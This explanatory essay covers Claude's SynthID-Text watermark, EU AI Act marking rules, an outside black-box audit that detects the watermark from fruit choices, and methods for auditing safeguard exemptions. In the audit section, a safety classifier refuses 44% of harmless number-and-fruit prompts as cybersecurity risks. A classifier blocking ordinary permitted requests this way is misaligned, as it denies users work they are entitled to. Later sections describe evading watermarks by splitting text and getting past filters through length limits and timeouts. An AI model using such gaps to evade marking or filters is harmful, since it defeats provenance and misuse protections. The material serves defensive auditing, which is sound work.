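Anthropic announced in August 2026 that future Claude models would use a version of SynthID-Text. Its *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) says "the watermark isn't applied" where an exact output is required, such as after "2 + 2 =". It also says that code generally has less watermarking than some other text, though comments can carry the mark.

Taken literally, this describes an exemption like SWEET's, but Anthropic seems more likely to mean that the watermark has no effect when a tournament has only one serious candidate. The same article says that after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", the watermark "would have nothing to act on". Anthropic mentions no entropy threshold, and a version of SynthID-Text would produce this effect without one. Still, Anthropic's wording doesn't rule out a switch.

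The two would differ when one token is very likely but not certain. If one token has a 95% chance and another has 5%, a single tournament round gives an average score of about 0.524, while a switch that skipped this choice would give 0.5. Someone with the key and the model's probabilities could tell them apart by averaging the scores of several thousand such tokens.

Which reading is right hardly matters to most people who want to know whether Claude wrote a program. If most of the watermark is in the comments, as in Lin and colleagues' tests of SWEET, code without comments will be difficult to identify as Claude's. Anthropic expects the watermark to have a negligible effect on the code itself, which is good for programmers but means the code contains little evidence to detect.

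Similarly, if Claude proofreads a person's 1,000-token essay and corrects 20 tokens, the other 980 carry no mark. Even if every correction were a choice between two equally good tokens, one tournament round would raise the essay's average score from 0.5 to only 0.5025, far too little to detect. This is probably the right result, because a person wrote almost all of the text. A translation by Claude does carry the mark, because Claude chooses every word.

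### Claude's documented gaps

By December 2026, Anthropic had extended the watermark to many models released before August. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists cases in which the mark may be missing or undetectable, including very short passages and text that someone has heavily edited, paraphrased, translated or mixed into other writing. Light editing probably won't remove the mark completely.

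A more unusual gap affects six older models: Opus 3, Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5. Their text may not reliably carry the watermark if a developer changes any of three settings from its default:

- Temperature makes the model's choices more or less predictable.
- Top-k limits the choice to a fixed number of the most likely tokens.
- Top-p limits it to the most likely tokens that together reach a chosen probability.

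Lower entropy could explain part of this. If two tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20%, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 makes them about 94% and 6%. In one tournament round, the detector would need about eight times as many tokens to get the same evidence. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most likely token, which leaves no choice for the watermark to influence.

But a higher temperature normally makes a watermark easier to detect, and Anthropic's warning covers any change from the default. SynthID-Text itself works with any temperature above zero and any top-k of at least two, according to Dathathri and colleagues. The gap may therefore come from how Anthropic added the watermark to these models. Anthropic doesn't give a reason, so it is unclear whether the gap is a deliberate exemption or a technical limitation the company accepted.

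A developer can cause this condition by changing one number, so *q* may be close to 1, unlike in ordinary use. People who chat with Claude in Anthropic's app don't normally control these settings. The easiest way to avoid the gap is to use a newer model, since Anthropic gives no such warning for those.

The list of affected models has grown. Before November 10, Anthropic's support page included the warning only for Sonnet 4.6. Several of the other models had no text watermark at all then, so even an unreliable one was an improvement.

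### Faster generation with a weaker mark

Speculative sampling, a technique that makes models faster, can also weaken a watermark. A small model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them together, which is quicker than writing them one by one. The large model keeps the drafted tokens up to the first one it rejects, then replaces that one.

Dathathri and colleagues offer two ways to combine SynthID-Text with speculative sampling, in which a small model drafts tokens and a large model accepts or rejects them. The first keeps the watermark as easy to detect as before but may slow generation, while the second preserves the speed but may make the watermark harder to detect. In a test of the second, Gemma 2B drafted three tokens at a time for Gemma 7B, which accepted about as many with the watermark as without it.

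The faster version loses some of the evidence used for detection, but it isn't an exemption, because no rule leaves particular tokens unmarked. An auditor would therefore have to measure the detection rate rather than count skipped tokens. Dathathri and colleagues also propose a detector that learns from examples of marked and unmarked text, which recovers some of the lost evidence. Anthropic says that watermarking has a negligible effect on Claude's speed, but that doesn't show whether it uses either method.

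### From quality to reliability in the EU's rules

Anthropic introduced its watermark to comply with Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of generative AI to mark their output in a machine-readable format so that others can detect it as AI-generated. The marking has to work reliably, withstand editing and be compatible with other systems, but only "as far as this is technically feasible". Feasibility depends partly on the cost, the current technology and the type of content.

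Independent experts wrote a voluntary code of practice with more detailed rules, and their reason for treating short text differently changed as they worked on it. In the European Commission's *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, from December 2025, the experts asked for advice on software code and on other difficult content, such as very short texts. They worried that marking this other content would greatly reduce its quality or usefulness, and suggested that thresholds might be needed.

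The European Commission's *Second Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (March 2026) exempts very short text only where a watermark would fail the reliability requirements. This is a better reason than protecting quality, because a non-distortionary watermark does no measurable harm to short answers, but they give the detector too little evidence. The draft also asks providers to measure accuracy at different lengths and levels of entropy, which would keep a good average for essays from hiding poor detection of code.

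The final code, from June 10, 2026, requires providers to watermark free-form text of more than 200 tokens (about 150 words) but lets them leave shorter text unmarked, according to a summary by the law firm Freshfields, *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026). Freshfields mentions no similar exemption for computer code.

The code requires at least two kinds of mark on most content, usually a watermark and signed metadata, which is information attached to a file. Free-form text can't carry metadata, so it needs only the watermark. The exemption for short messages therefore removes the only mark the code would otherwise require.

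### When the duties apply

Article 50(2) took effect in stages:

| Date | Duty |
|---|---|
| August 2, 2026 | New AI systems must mark their output |
| December 2, 2026 | Systems already on the market before August 2 must do so too |
| February 2, 2027 | Signatories of the code must make their watermark detectors interoperable |

The December date comes from the Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the AI Act. According to Diritto Bancario (2026), an Italian legal publication, the extra time applies only to systems that were on the market before August 2.

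Marking is mandatory, but signing the code is voluntary. The European Commission says about 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, and it has confirmed that the code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. Providers that don't sign must show that their own methods are adequate. Garina (2026), in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. Garina also reports that draft guidelines excluded ordinary spellchecking and grammar correction from Article 50, which would cover much of the proofreading that Claude's watermark can't register.

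The 200-token limit may change. The European Commission's question-and-answer page, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, says the code will be reviewed at least every two years.

### Is 200 tokens a sensible limit?

Detection improves gradually with length, so nothing special happens at 200 tokens. Under the assumptions used earlier for a 500-token response, with marked tokens averaging 0.52 and 1% of unmarked texts wrongly flagged, the detection rates are roughly:

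| Length | Marked texts detected |
|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 22% |
| 100 tokens | 44% |
| 200 tokens | 78% |
| 500 tokens | 99.5% |

The figures would be higher for creative writing and much lower for code. A limit based only on token count is crude, because a 150-token poem may carry more evidence of a watermark than a 1,000-token program. But a provider can count tokens much more easily than it can predict how detectable the watermark in each text will be, and a regulator can check the count.

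Even where the code requires a watermark, only specialists get access to less reliable detection methods, including watermark detection in free-form text, according to PLMJ, another law firm. This makes sense given the risk of false accusations. A teacher who ran a detector with a 1% error rate on 300 human-written essays would wrongly flag about three.

### Splitting a long text

Someone could try to avoid the watermark by requesting a long text in short parts. If a provider left every response under 200 tokens unmarked, ten responses of 150 tokens each would make a 1,500-token essay with no watermark. The user controls how much text each request asks for, so *q* would be close to 1.

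If the provider also watermarks short responses, splitting a long text into several of them does very little to prevent detection, because the evidence adds up again when someone joins the parts. The detector may misread the first four tokens of each part, since the seed for each token depends on the four before it, but these are under 3% of a 150-token response. Google's detector also ignores repeated phrases, which would remove a little more of the evidence.

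The second draft would have given regulators an argument against a provider that let users split a text across several short responses. It lists very small content among the operational constraints that may affect how well a watermark works, but says providers can't use these constraints to circumvent marking. How much protection this gives depends on whether a regulator treats ten related responses as one text or as ten separate texts.

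### Why mark short text anyway

The exemption is also awkward to use because a model writes one token at a time, and the provider often doesn't know at the start whether the response will exceed 200 tokens. The provider could leave the first 200 tokens unmarked, but then a 500-token response would have only 300 marked tokens. With the same assumptions as before, a detector that scored the whole response would catch 73% of such texts instead of 99.5%.

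Watermarking all text is simpler than exempting some of it, and Google found almost no loss of speed or quality in its tests. A short answer may also later become part of a longer document, where its watermark helps the detector.

The main danger with short text is that a detector will draw a conclusion from too little evidence. A provider can prevent this and still watermark the text by using a detector that declines to give a verdict when it is uncertain. Dathathri and colleagues describe such a detector, which keeps the error rate low for the texts it does judge. The exemption still frees a provider from having to guarantee reliable detection of a two-sentence reply, even if the provider watermarks it.

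Anthropic appears not to exempt short text, code or passages with one right answer from its watermark. It writes that the watermark applies to all text generated by supported models, and that detection is limited for very short passages.

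## An outside test of the watermark in Claude

Anthropic hasn't published how many tokens go into each seed in Claude's version of SynthID-Text, how the software treats repeated phrases, or whether anything else switches the watermark off. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) tried to detect the watermark from Claude's answers alone. A published test detected no watermark in Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic lists as watermarked. A redesigned test found a pattern that is probably the watermark, but the result failed a condition Desyatirikov had set in advance.

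### How to look for a watermark without the key

After the same few tokens, SynthID-Text favours the same words, whatever came earlier in the sentence. Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks*, used this property to design a test that needs only a model's ordinary answers:

1. The tester asks the model to complete a sentence such as "I ate 3333" with a random word from a list of four fruits.
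2. The tester repeats this with ten verbs and nine digits, which makes 90 combinations, and collects many answers for each.
3. For the fruit that the model picks most often, the tester works out its share *p* of the answers in each combination and converts it to log(*p*/(1 − *p*)).
4. The tester flags a combination if this number is unusually high or low for its verb, meaning more than 1.96 times the estimated noise away from the verb's median.
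5. A score from 0 to 10 measures how well the flags line up with the digits. It is 10 if, for example, the fruit is unusually rare after one digit with all ten verbs and never unusual after another digit.
6. The tester shuffles the 90 numbers 10,000 times. The share of shuffles that score at least as high as the original is the p-value, and a very small one suggests a watermark.

The model may choose "plums" more often than "cherries", either in general or especially after "I picked", without affecting the result. The score rises only if the model's preference changes with the digit in the same way for many verbs.

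On open models, the median result was positive only when the model had the kind of watermark the test looks for. Each run cost less than $3. Gloaguen and colleagues also tested GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini 1.0 Pro and found no watermark. None of the three companies had said that these models carried one, so the results couldn't show whether the test would detect a watermark in a commercial service, which Fable 5.1 made it possible to check.

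Jovanović and colleagues later detected SynthID-Text with the test on a model they ran themselves, but only when they used the right number of digits. This is because repeated-context masking leaves a word unmarked when the tokens before it have already occurred. Suppose the seed uses four tokens and every digit is one token. In "I ate 33333", the last four digits repeat the four that came one step earlier, so the fruit after them is unmarked. When Desyatirikov increased the number of digits from four to five on a local model, the score fell from 10 to 0.

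### When the prompt counts as a repeat

SynthID-Text's published code doesn't count phrases copied from the prompt as repeats. Desyatirikov changed only this, by adding the prompt's phrases to the record of used phrases, and ran the test on three versions of Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model. The score was 9 with the standard watermark, 1 with no watermark, and 1 with the prompt's phrases in the record.

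The test causes this failure by requiring the model to copy "I ate 3333" from the prompt. The software treats the digits as a repeat and draws the fruit from the model's original probabilities. The watermark is still active wherever the wording is new. Collecting more answers would only give a more precise estimate of the original probabilities, which don't depend on the key.

The experiment shows that a company could run a working watermark that this test would never detect. Khachaturov and colleagues recommend counting the prompt, but the experiment doesn't show that Anthropic does so.

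The test can also miss a weak watermark. When Desyatirikov cut the tournament to a single round, the test found the watermark in only 13% of trials, even with 1,000 answers for each combination. With two rounds, ten answers for each combination were enough to find it every time. The threshold for a flag depends partly on how much the verbs differ from one another, and extra answers don't reduce those differences.

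### Two redesigns that gave false alarms

If copying is the problem, the tester can keep the number out of the prompt. Desyatirikov first asked the model to write a number made of several copies of a given digit. Both watermarked versions of Qwen scored 8, but the unwatermarked version scored 6. Naming a digit in the instruction had made the model associate particular digits with particular fruits, and this test can't distinguish those associations from a watermark.

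Desyatirikov then asked for two lines, each with a number and a fruit. In some requests the second line had to repeat the first line's number, so that masking would leave the second fruit unmarked. In others the numbers differed, so the watermark would apply. If the second fruit differed between the two kinds of request, that would suggest masking.

This version gave the right result on all three local models. On Claude, it was positive for Fable 5.1 and for Haiku 4.5, which had no watermark at the time. The instruction changed the answers before anything could repeat. Fable chose bananas as its first fruit in 42% of responses when it had to write the same number twice, and in 13% when the numbers differed. Neither model chose the same fruit for both lines, so a difference in the first fruit also affected the second.

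If Desyatirikov had tested only Fable, this would have looked like strong evidence of a watermark. Local models could not have revealed the mistake, because they didn't react to the instruction the same way.

### The September audit

Desyatirikov tested Claude between September 6 and 13, 2026, first running the early tests on Fable in ten configurations. They varied the length of the number and the list of fruits, used words instead of digits, sent requests singly or in batches, and sometimes had Claude write a paragraph first. None of these tests detected a watermark. One was uninformative because Fable answered "pears" 612 times out of 628. The other nine scored 2 at most, while the local model with the standard watermark scored 9 or 10 with about as many answers.

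The final design used nine forty-digit numbers with a space after each digit. They differed only in the last digit, so that Claude would have little reason to treat them differently. Claude had to write a number without the spaces and add plums, limes, dates or kiwis. The compact number first appears in the answer, so the watermark should apply to the fruit even if the software counts phrases from the prompt. Claude appears to group digits in threes, so the compact number and the spaces around it cover about sixteen tokens.

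Fable's choice of fruit depended heavily on the verb, so Desyatirikov also changed the shuffling to compare digits only within the same verb. A plan written before the main run set the conditions for announcing a detection. Fable's p-value had to be below 0.01 and Haiku's above 0.05, both models had to vary their answers enough, and refusals could not cluster on particular numbers. Desyatirikov later added Sonnet 5 as a second unmarked model.

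| Model | Watermark in September | Refused | Score | p-value | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | Yes | 44% | 4 | 0.0005 | 0.57 |
| Haiku 4.5 | No | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| Sonnet 5 | No | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.12 |

The shift measures how much the last digit changes the share of answers that name the model's favourite fruit, after allowing for the verb. It is the difference in that share between the digit that raises it most and the digit that lowers it most. Fable chose kiwis in about 70% of its answers when the number ended in 1 or 2, and in about 20% when it ended in 3 or 5.

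Fable's p-value met the plan's condition, but the refusals didn't. The model's safety classifier blocked 44% of the requests as cybersecurity risks, although they asked only for a number and a fruit. In the first round, it blocked between 78 and 177 requests depending on the last digit. Desyatirikov therefore recorded the result as inconclusive. That was the right decision, because a classifier that blocked some answers more than others could create a pattern even without a watermark. For example, if it tended to block answers with kiwis after a 3, kiwis would look rare after a 3.

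Later checks make this less likely. Combinations with more refusals didn't have higher or lower shares of kiwis, and the shift was still 0.55 among combinations with refusal rates below 30%. When the prompt contained the same numbers without spaces, the classifier refused none of 2,304 requests. This suggests it was reacting to the prompt, in which case it couldn't have favoured one fruit over another.

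The score is also sensitive to how the noise is estimated. The original paper and its published code do this differently, and the plan used the code's method. With the paper's method, Fable's p-value rises from 0.0005 to 0.055, because a score of 4 depends on only one or two combinations crossing the threshold. The shift is steadier, staying between 0.50 and 0.66 in 100 smaller samples from the same data.

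The run with no refusals also had a shift of only 0.10 and a score of 1. Claude was copying the number from the prompt in that run, so this result is expected if Anthropic's software counts phrases from the prompt as repeats.

### The November re-test

By November 8, Anthropic had listed Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5 as watermarked. Desyatirikov gave both models the September prompts again and added two models that had been watermarked since release. This time, the classifiers did not refuse any prompts.

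| Model | Shift in September | Shift in November | Score in November | Correlation with Fable's pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 0.12 | 0.47 | 4 | 0.86 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | | 0.48 | 5 | 0.78 |
| Haiku 5.5 | | 0.39 | 0 | 0.89 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0 | 0.52 |

Sonnet 5's shift had almost quadrupled, and the digits that made it choose kiwis were mostly the same as for Fable. Its p-value of 0.016 fell between the plan's limits for a detection and for no effect, so the formal result was again inconclusive. Sonnet 5.5 met all the conditions for a detection, though the plan had listed it only as an exploratory test. Haiku 5.5 scored 0 because it chose kiwis so often that few combinations stood out, but its shift followed the same pattern.

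Haiku 4.5 still showed no sign of the watermark, and nobody outside Anthropic knows why. Anthropic warns that this model's watermark may be unreliable when a developer changes certain settings, but Desyatirikov reports using the defaults. The model copied the forty digits correctly in only 46% of responses, and a wrong digit can change the seed. These errors might roughly halve a shift like Sonnet 5's, to about 0.24, but the measured shift was 0.13. A different secret key wouldn't explain the result either, since it would change which digits make kiwis more likely without removing the effect.

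### What could have caused the shift

Desyatirikov considers three explanations for the shift on Fable: a watermark, a natural preference, and selection by the safety classifier.

The best evidence for a watermark is Sonnet 5, which showed the shift only after Anthropic began marking its output, even though the prompts were identical. The four models with the shift also share much of its pattern, as they would if Anthropic used the same key for all of them. Haiku 4.5 is the main evidence against a watermark. Two earlier trials on Fable also found nothing, although Fable had to assemble a long number in those too. But those trials used so few answers that they would have had only about an even chance of detecting the effect.

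The second possibility is that Fable simply likes kiwis after some digits. Desyatirikov ran the forty-digit test on Qwen3-8B, a larger open model, and found that a model can have a shift this big without any watermark:

| Source of the number | Standard watermark | Watermark that counts the prompt | No watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied from the prompt | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Assembled from spaced digits | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.59 |

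The unmarked model's shift of 0.59 is about as large as Fable's, and it almost disappears when the model copies the number. A natural preference could therefore explain both of Fable's September results, the large shift with spaced digits and the small one when it copies the number. This also weakens the case that Anthropic's software counts the prompt.

A natural preference doesn't explain why Sonnet 5 changed between September and November, unless Anthropic altered something else about the model then. Anthropic doesn't say on its page whether it did. Even if it did, the new pattern would have to resemble Fable's by coincidence or because the models had similar training. Sonnet 5's much weaker September pattern already correlated with Fable's at 0.53, but with only nine digits that could easily be chance. The digits Fable chose most often also changed when Desyatirikov replaced the first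 39 digits of the number. That fits a watermark, whose seed would change with those digits, better than a preference for numbers ending in 1 or 2. However, the classifier blocked 37% of the requests in that run, and the run's planned score was not significant.

The safety classifier's uneven refusals could have distorted Fable's results, but they can't explain the same pattern on three models with no refusals.

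Desyatirikov concludes that the shift is most plausibly a watermark with shared keys, and this seems right. The comparison of Sonnet 5 with itself is the main evidence, because the unmarked Qwen model shows that neither a large shift nor a low p-value is enough to establish a watermark.

It is unclear whether Claude leaves words unmarked after phrases from the prompt. Repeating the copying test on Sonnet 5 would help, because Sonnet had only a small shift before it had a watermark. If the shift stayed near 0.1 with a copied number and near 0.5 with spaced digits, a natural preference would be much less likely to explain the difference.

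### Desyatirikov's checklist

The audit ends with eight checks for anyone testing a company's model for a watermark:

- Try the exact test, with the same number of answers, on a model known to have the watermark.
- Include unmarked models from the same company, since local models may not share their habits.
- Make sure the model's choice is open in each combination, not just on average.
- Find out how the model splits the text into tokens, because the seed depends on tokens and not on digits.
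- State what the test assumes about the keys, the length of the seed and the treatment of the prompt.
- Check whether refusals or badly formatted answers cluster on some inputs.
- Check that the wording of the request doesn't itself change the answers.
- Look at the whole pattern, in case one conspicuous number produces the entire effect.

The advice on unmarked models is already hard to put into practice because, by December, Anthropic listed a text watermark for every model in its table. A new auditor would have to rely on responses collected earlier, such as those Desyatirikov kept from September.

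### What access to the detector would settle

Researchers could answer some of these questions directly with a detector that has Anthropic's key. Desyatirikov had no access to the detector and has asked for it. In early December, Anthropic was offering it in a private preview to eligible organisations, including independent researchers.

An auditor could use the detector to check whether Fable 5.1 and Haiku 4.5 produce marked text when developers use them in the ordinary way. The passages would have to be longer than the test answers, which contain only one real choice each. If Haiku's passages carried the mark, the test must have missed it. If they didn't, Anthropic's table would be wrong about that model, at least for some uses. A mark in Fable's text wouldn't prove that the watermark caused the preference for kiwis, because the two could be unrelated.

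*Watermarks Without Verification* argues that nobody outside Anthropic can currently check either users' complaints about Claude's watermark or the company's assurances. Tests on open models show how SynthID-Text behaves in general, but not how Anthropic has configured it. The paper proposes that companies release matched answers with and without the watermark, along with a detector that reports a score instead of only a verdict, which it says would take few resources.

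Scores are much more useful than verdicts for finding exemptions. Under the assumptions used earlier for 500-token texts, a detector catches about 99.5% of fully marked texts. If an undisclosed exemption left 30% of the tokens unmarked, it would still catch about 86%. With ten texts of each kind, an auditor who received only verdicts would expect ten detections in one group and eight or nine in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An auditor who received scores would expect the two groups' averages to differ by more than three standard errors.

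*Watermarks Without Verification* also recommends that companies disclose whether they switch the watermark off for predictable text, at what threshold, and for what share of each type of content, which would be the skip rate. According to the paper, a company has "every reason to switch the watermark off where entropy is low", and no company says whether it does.

An objection is that these details would help people avoid the watermark. The paper replies that they reveal nothing about the key, and that known methods of removing a watermark, such as paraphrasing, don't depend on them. This is convincing for the strength of the watermark or a threshold for predictable text, but less so for an exemption that users can trigger deliberately, because knowing the condition is most of what they need. A detector that shows scores to everyone has a similar drawback, since people could keep editing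 a text until its score fell. The paper mentions giving scores only to accredited auditors as a compromise.

The other three requirements need cooperation from more than one company. They are independent audits of how companies manage their keys and detectors, an agreed method for evaluating watermarks, and a common way to submit a text to every company's detector. Without an agreed evaluation method, the same watermark could pass one benchmark and fail another.

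Even full access to the detector wouldn't confirm Anthropic's assurance that the watermark can't identify a customer. If each customer had a separate key, the company could trace a text by checking which key matched, without adding anything to the text. *Watermarks Without Verification* says that no outside experiment could distinguish separate keys from a single shared one, but that may be too pessimistic. If the shift that Desyatirikov found is the watermark, two customers could run the same test on the same model and compare results. Separate keys should favour kiwis after different digits, so matching results would suggest that those two customers share a key. They wouldn't rule out a special key for someone else.

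## How auditors can find and measure exemptions

An auditor working inside a company can make a check time out and look in the logs to see whether the message went through. Desyatirikov had no such access to Claude and had to infer the watermark's behaviour from the model's choice of fruit. Outsiders can still find exemptions, mainly by testing the limits that companies publish.

### A procedure in five steps

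1. List the exemptions in the code, the configuration and the documentation.
2. Test just below and just above each limit.
3. In a test environment, make each check slow or unavailable on purpose, which engineers call fault injection.
4. Follow requests down every fallback path.
5. Confirm that each skipped check leaves a record.

For each safeguard, the auditor needs to know what happens when the check is late, isn't available in a region, returns an error or receives an input it can't read. The answers are usually in time limits, maximum lengths, default settings and the code that handles errors. Manuals and a customer's settings aren't enough without the code, because manuals go out of date and the settings don't show defaults that nobody has changed.

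Testing on both sides of a limit shows whether the limit affects detection. For a guard model that reads up to 512 tokens, an auditor could put the same forbidden passage at the end of a 500-token message and a 530-token message. If the guard catches it only in the shorter message, the limit is the likely cause. A test at exactly 512 tokens is also useful, since programmers often confuse "more than" with "at least".

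Auditors can do all of this without dangerous text. If the filter has a blocklist, they can add a made-up word to it and check whether messages containing the word get through. If the filter's classifiers run separately from the blocklist, the classifiers need their own test.

Fault injection should cover several kinds of failure, because software often handles them differently. For example, an auditor who only disconnected Fiddler's service would conclude that the gateway fails closed and miss that it fails open by default when the service times out. A fuller test would also make the service answer just before and just after the time limit, return an error, and return nothing. The auditor should then remove the fault and check that the safeguard starts working again, since some systems stop calling a service that keeps failing and may not resume immediately.

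A test environment protects real users from these experiments, but its settings may differ from those of the live system. Comparing the two configurations first is quick and can prevent a useless audit.

The number of fallback paths multiplies quickly. An application with three models, streamed and unstreamed answers, and messages with and without attachments has 12 paths. Auditors need to test each one with at least one message the safeguard should block and one it should allow, because a path that blocks everything may be broken.

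The auditor checks the records by comparing the number of skips they caused with the number logged. If 100 injected timeouts leave only 80 log entries, the true skip rate is probably about a quarter higher than the logged rate. Each record needs to include the time, the safeguard, the trigger and what happened to the request. It can leave out the user's text, which avoids some of the privacy problems that practitioners described in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Someone also has to read the records. Azure reports an unapplied filter in its response, but many applications may never check for it.

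### Four measures for each exemption

For each exemption, the auditor should report:

- the skip rate, and whether it counts requests, tokens or something else
- the detection rate when the trigger is present, meaning the share of harmful cases that the rest of the system still stops
- who can bring the trigger about, and at what cost
- the harm possible before the safeguard applies again

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) presented in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, suggests a way to measure how much protection an exemption removes. Experts write a representative set of harmful requests, and a red team playing the attackers tries to get them answered. The developer plots the time each red team member spends against the number of requests fulfilled, then adjusts the curves for measures tested separately, such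 as banning accounts.

An auditor could measure how much a single exemption weakens a safeguard by having two teams try to bypass the safeguard and telling only one of them about the exemption. If the uninformed team needs 20 hours for its first success and the informed team needs ten minutes, the safeguard offers little protection against anyone who learns of the exemption. The auditor would have to make sure that the test requests can trigger the exemption, because a representative set might never do so.

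A single average detection rate hides all four measures. Suppose a chat assistant stops 98% of harmful requests when its filter runs, and 60% when it doesn't, because the model refuses some by itself. It has two exemptions:

| Measure | Filter times out | Message is too long for the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Skip rate | 0.1% of requests | 0.1% of requests |
| Harmful requests stopped when the trigger is present | 60% | 60% |
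| Who can cause it, and at what cost | Users can only wait for an outage | Any user, free, in under a minute |
| Harm possible | One harmful answer | One harmful answer, or an email the assistant sends |

If harmful requests meet the triggers as often as other requests do, the assistant stops 97.9% of them on average, barely less than with no exemptions. This average doesn't reflect that any user can raise the miss rate from 2% to 40%, or that a missed request could send an email. It would be the same if the assistant had no length limit and timeouts were twice as common, though that system would be much safer. The miss-rate formula for ordinary traffic has this problem when someone can cause the trigger.

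An average also depends on what the test set contains. Uber's benchmark of short messages, for example, doesn't measure what happens when a message exceeds the guard's length limit.

### How many tests it takes

NIST has criticised AI benchmarks on similar grounds. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations*, the agency found that common evaluations often conflate different measures of performance or fail to quantify uncertainty. For exemptions, the uncertainty is easy to calculate. If a safeguard skips a share *s* of requests at random, the probability of seeing no skip in *n* requests is (1 − *s*)ⁿ. The highest skip rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence makes this probability 5%:

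(1 − *s*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *s* ≈ 3/*n*

An auditor who sees no skips in 3,000 random requests can be 95% confident that the skip rate is below 3/3,000, or 0.1%, but not that it is zero. The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20 (2.996), rounded up.

An auditor needs about 30,000 random requests for a 95% chance of seeing, at least once, an exemption that affects one request in 10,000. A single test at the limit that triggers the exemption is enough to find it. If the trigger causes a skip only half the time, five tests give a 97% chance of seeing at least one skip.

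Random sampling remains useful because it can reveal exemptions that nobody thought to list. It can also give a rough estimate of the skip rate. If three of 30,000 requests skip the check, the best estimate is one in 10,000, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about one in 48,000 to one in 3,400. If injected faults have shown that the log is complete, the auditor can count skips across all traffic instead of sampling.

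The 3/*n* rule assumes that skips are independent, but skips caused by timeouts often aren't. Suppose a filter fails for nine consecutive hours each year, or 0.1% of the time. An auditor who draws 30,000 requests from a single day will miss the outage more than 99% of the time and conclude that the skip rate is below 0.01%. Sampling across the whole year would fix this, but it is faster to inject the fault.

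Auditors who test many exemptions also need a stricter rule, because with 20 separate 95% bounds, one could be wrong on average. Using 6/*n* as each bound gives at least 95% confidence that all 20 are right.

### Working without inside access

An outsider can usually see whether the system answered, but not whether the check ran. In the chat assistant above, the length limit alone lowers the average from 98% to 97.96%. Even an outsider who knew the 98% figure exactly would need to send about 840,000 random harmful requests to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop, using a test with a 5% false-alarm rate. The company would probably ban the account long before the outsider could send that many.

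An outside auditor could do nearly as well as one with inside access by sending ten harmful test messages just above the limit. At least two would get through 95% of the time if the exemption exists, and less than 2% of the time if it doesn't. But the outside auditor has to know or guess where the limit is, so documentation of the limit would help far more than extra test messages.

A business that buys a filter as a service can test more than an ordinary user can. It can disconnect the filter at its own gateway and see what its application does, though it can't make Microsoft's or Google's servers run slowly. Rao and colleagues report that participants in 2025 workshops complained about this lack of visibility, saying they couldn't see what other companies' applications did with their data. The workshops included more than ten federal agencies and about 200 outside experts.

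Desyatirikov advises testing unmarked models as well, and auditors can run a similar test on filters. If the company sells the same model with and without the filter, they can send identical messages to both, which helps to tell the filter's blocks from the model's own refusals.

Companies can also give selected outsiders more access. The law firm Burges Salmon reports that OpenAI let AISI test versions of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent trained to help without refusing, and let it read the safety monitor's reasoning. AISI found more than a dozen vulnerabilities, and OpenAI changed its product, policy enforcement and classifier training in response. It is unclear how many involved exemptions, or how many AISI would have found without this access.

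NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) recommends giving a red team at least as much information as an attacker would have, and stating what the team doesn't know about the safeguards. Without that statement, a reader can't tell whether the team found no exemption because none existed or because nobody told it about the time limit. An outsider should likewise report "no exemption found at these limits" rather than "no exemptions".

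### What current standards ask

OWASP, a nonprofit that ranks the main security risks in web applications, added "Mishandling of Exceptional Conditions" to its 2025 Top 10. According to Secure Code Warrior's *New Risk Category on the OWASP Top Ten* (2025), the category covers applications that fail to prevent, notice, or properly respond to unusual situations. *OWASP Top 10 2025*, a guide from the login software company Authgear, counts 24 kinds of weakness in the category and lists failing open as one of its themes.

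According to Secure Code Warrior, OWASP's advice on failing closed is to undo the whole transaction if something goes wrong partway through. This is sensible for an agent halfway through changing a customer's order, but it doesn't help with a streamed answer that the user has already read.

MITRE lists CWE-636, its entry on failing open, under the new OWASP category. To prevent this weakness, MITRE recommends dividing a product's components and resources so that a failure in one part doesn't affect the rest. In an AI application, that could mean running the prompt filter and the response filter on separate servers.

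MITRE's remark that few public reports concern this weakness dates from 2008. By 2026, GCVE's *Not Failing Securely ('Failing Open')*, a page in a public vulnerability database, linked 129 vulnerabilities to MITRE's entry. At least one is a withdrawn duplicate, and the list may omit others because MITRE advises people to use a more specific entry where one fits. Cybersecurity Help's *#VU125256 Not Failing Securely ('Failing Open') in OpenClaw* (2026) describes a recent case in which a user of OpenClaw, an AI agent that accepts plugins, could install an untrusted plugin despite a failed security scan. It rates the risk as low.

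MITRE's CWE entry defines failing open as a response to an error or failure, so it covers timeouts and outages. It doesn't obviously cover a filter that reads only the start of a long message, or a watermark that skips repeated phrases, because nothing has failed in either case. An auditor who worked only from this entry could overlook both.

Guidance written for AI is more general. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from February 2025, recommends that developers:

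1. state what their safeguards must achieve, against whom and under what assumptions
2. list the safeguards they plan to use
3. gather evidence that the safeguards work, with help from third parties
4. plan regular reassessments
5. decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient

AISI also sees value in giving the resulting justification to outside reviewers and publishing a redacted version. Its list of safeguards would be a good place to record exemptions, but AISI doesn't ask for them. NIST similarly asks developers to document the safeguards they have implemented and the evidence that these work. It comes closest to covering exemptions when it asks how developers apply safeguards across distribution channels. The answer could reveal that a model has a filter on one cloud platform and none on another.

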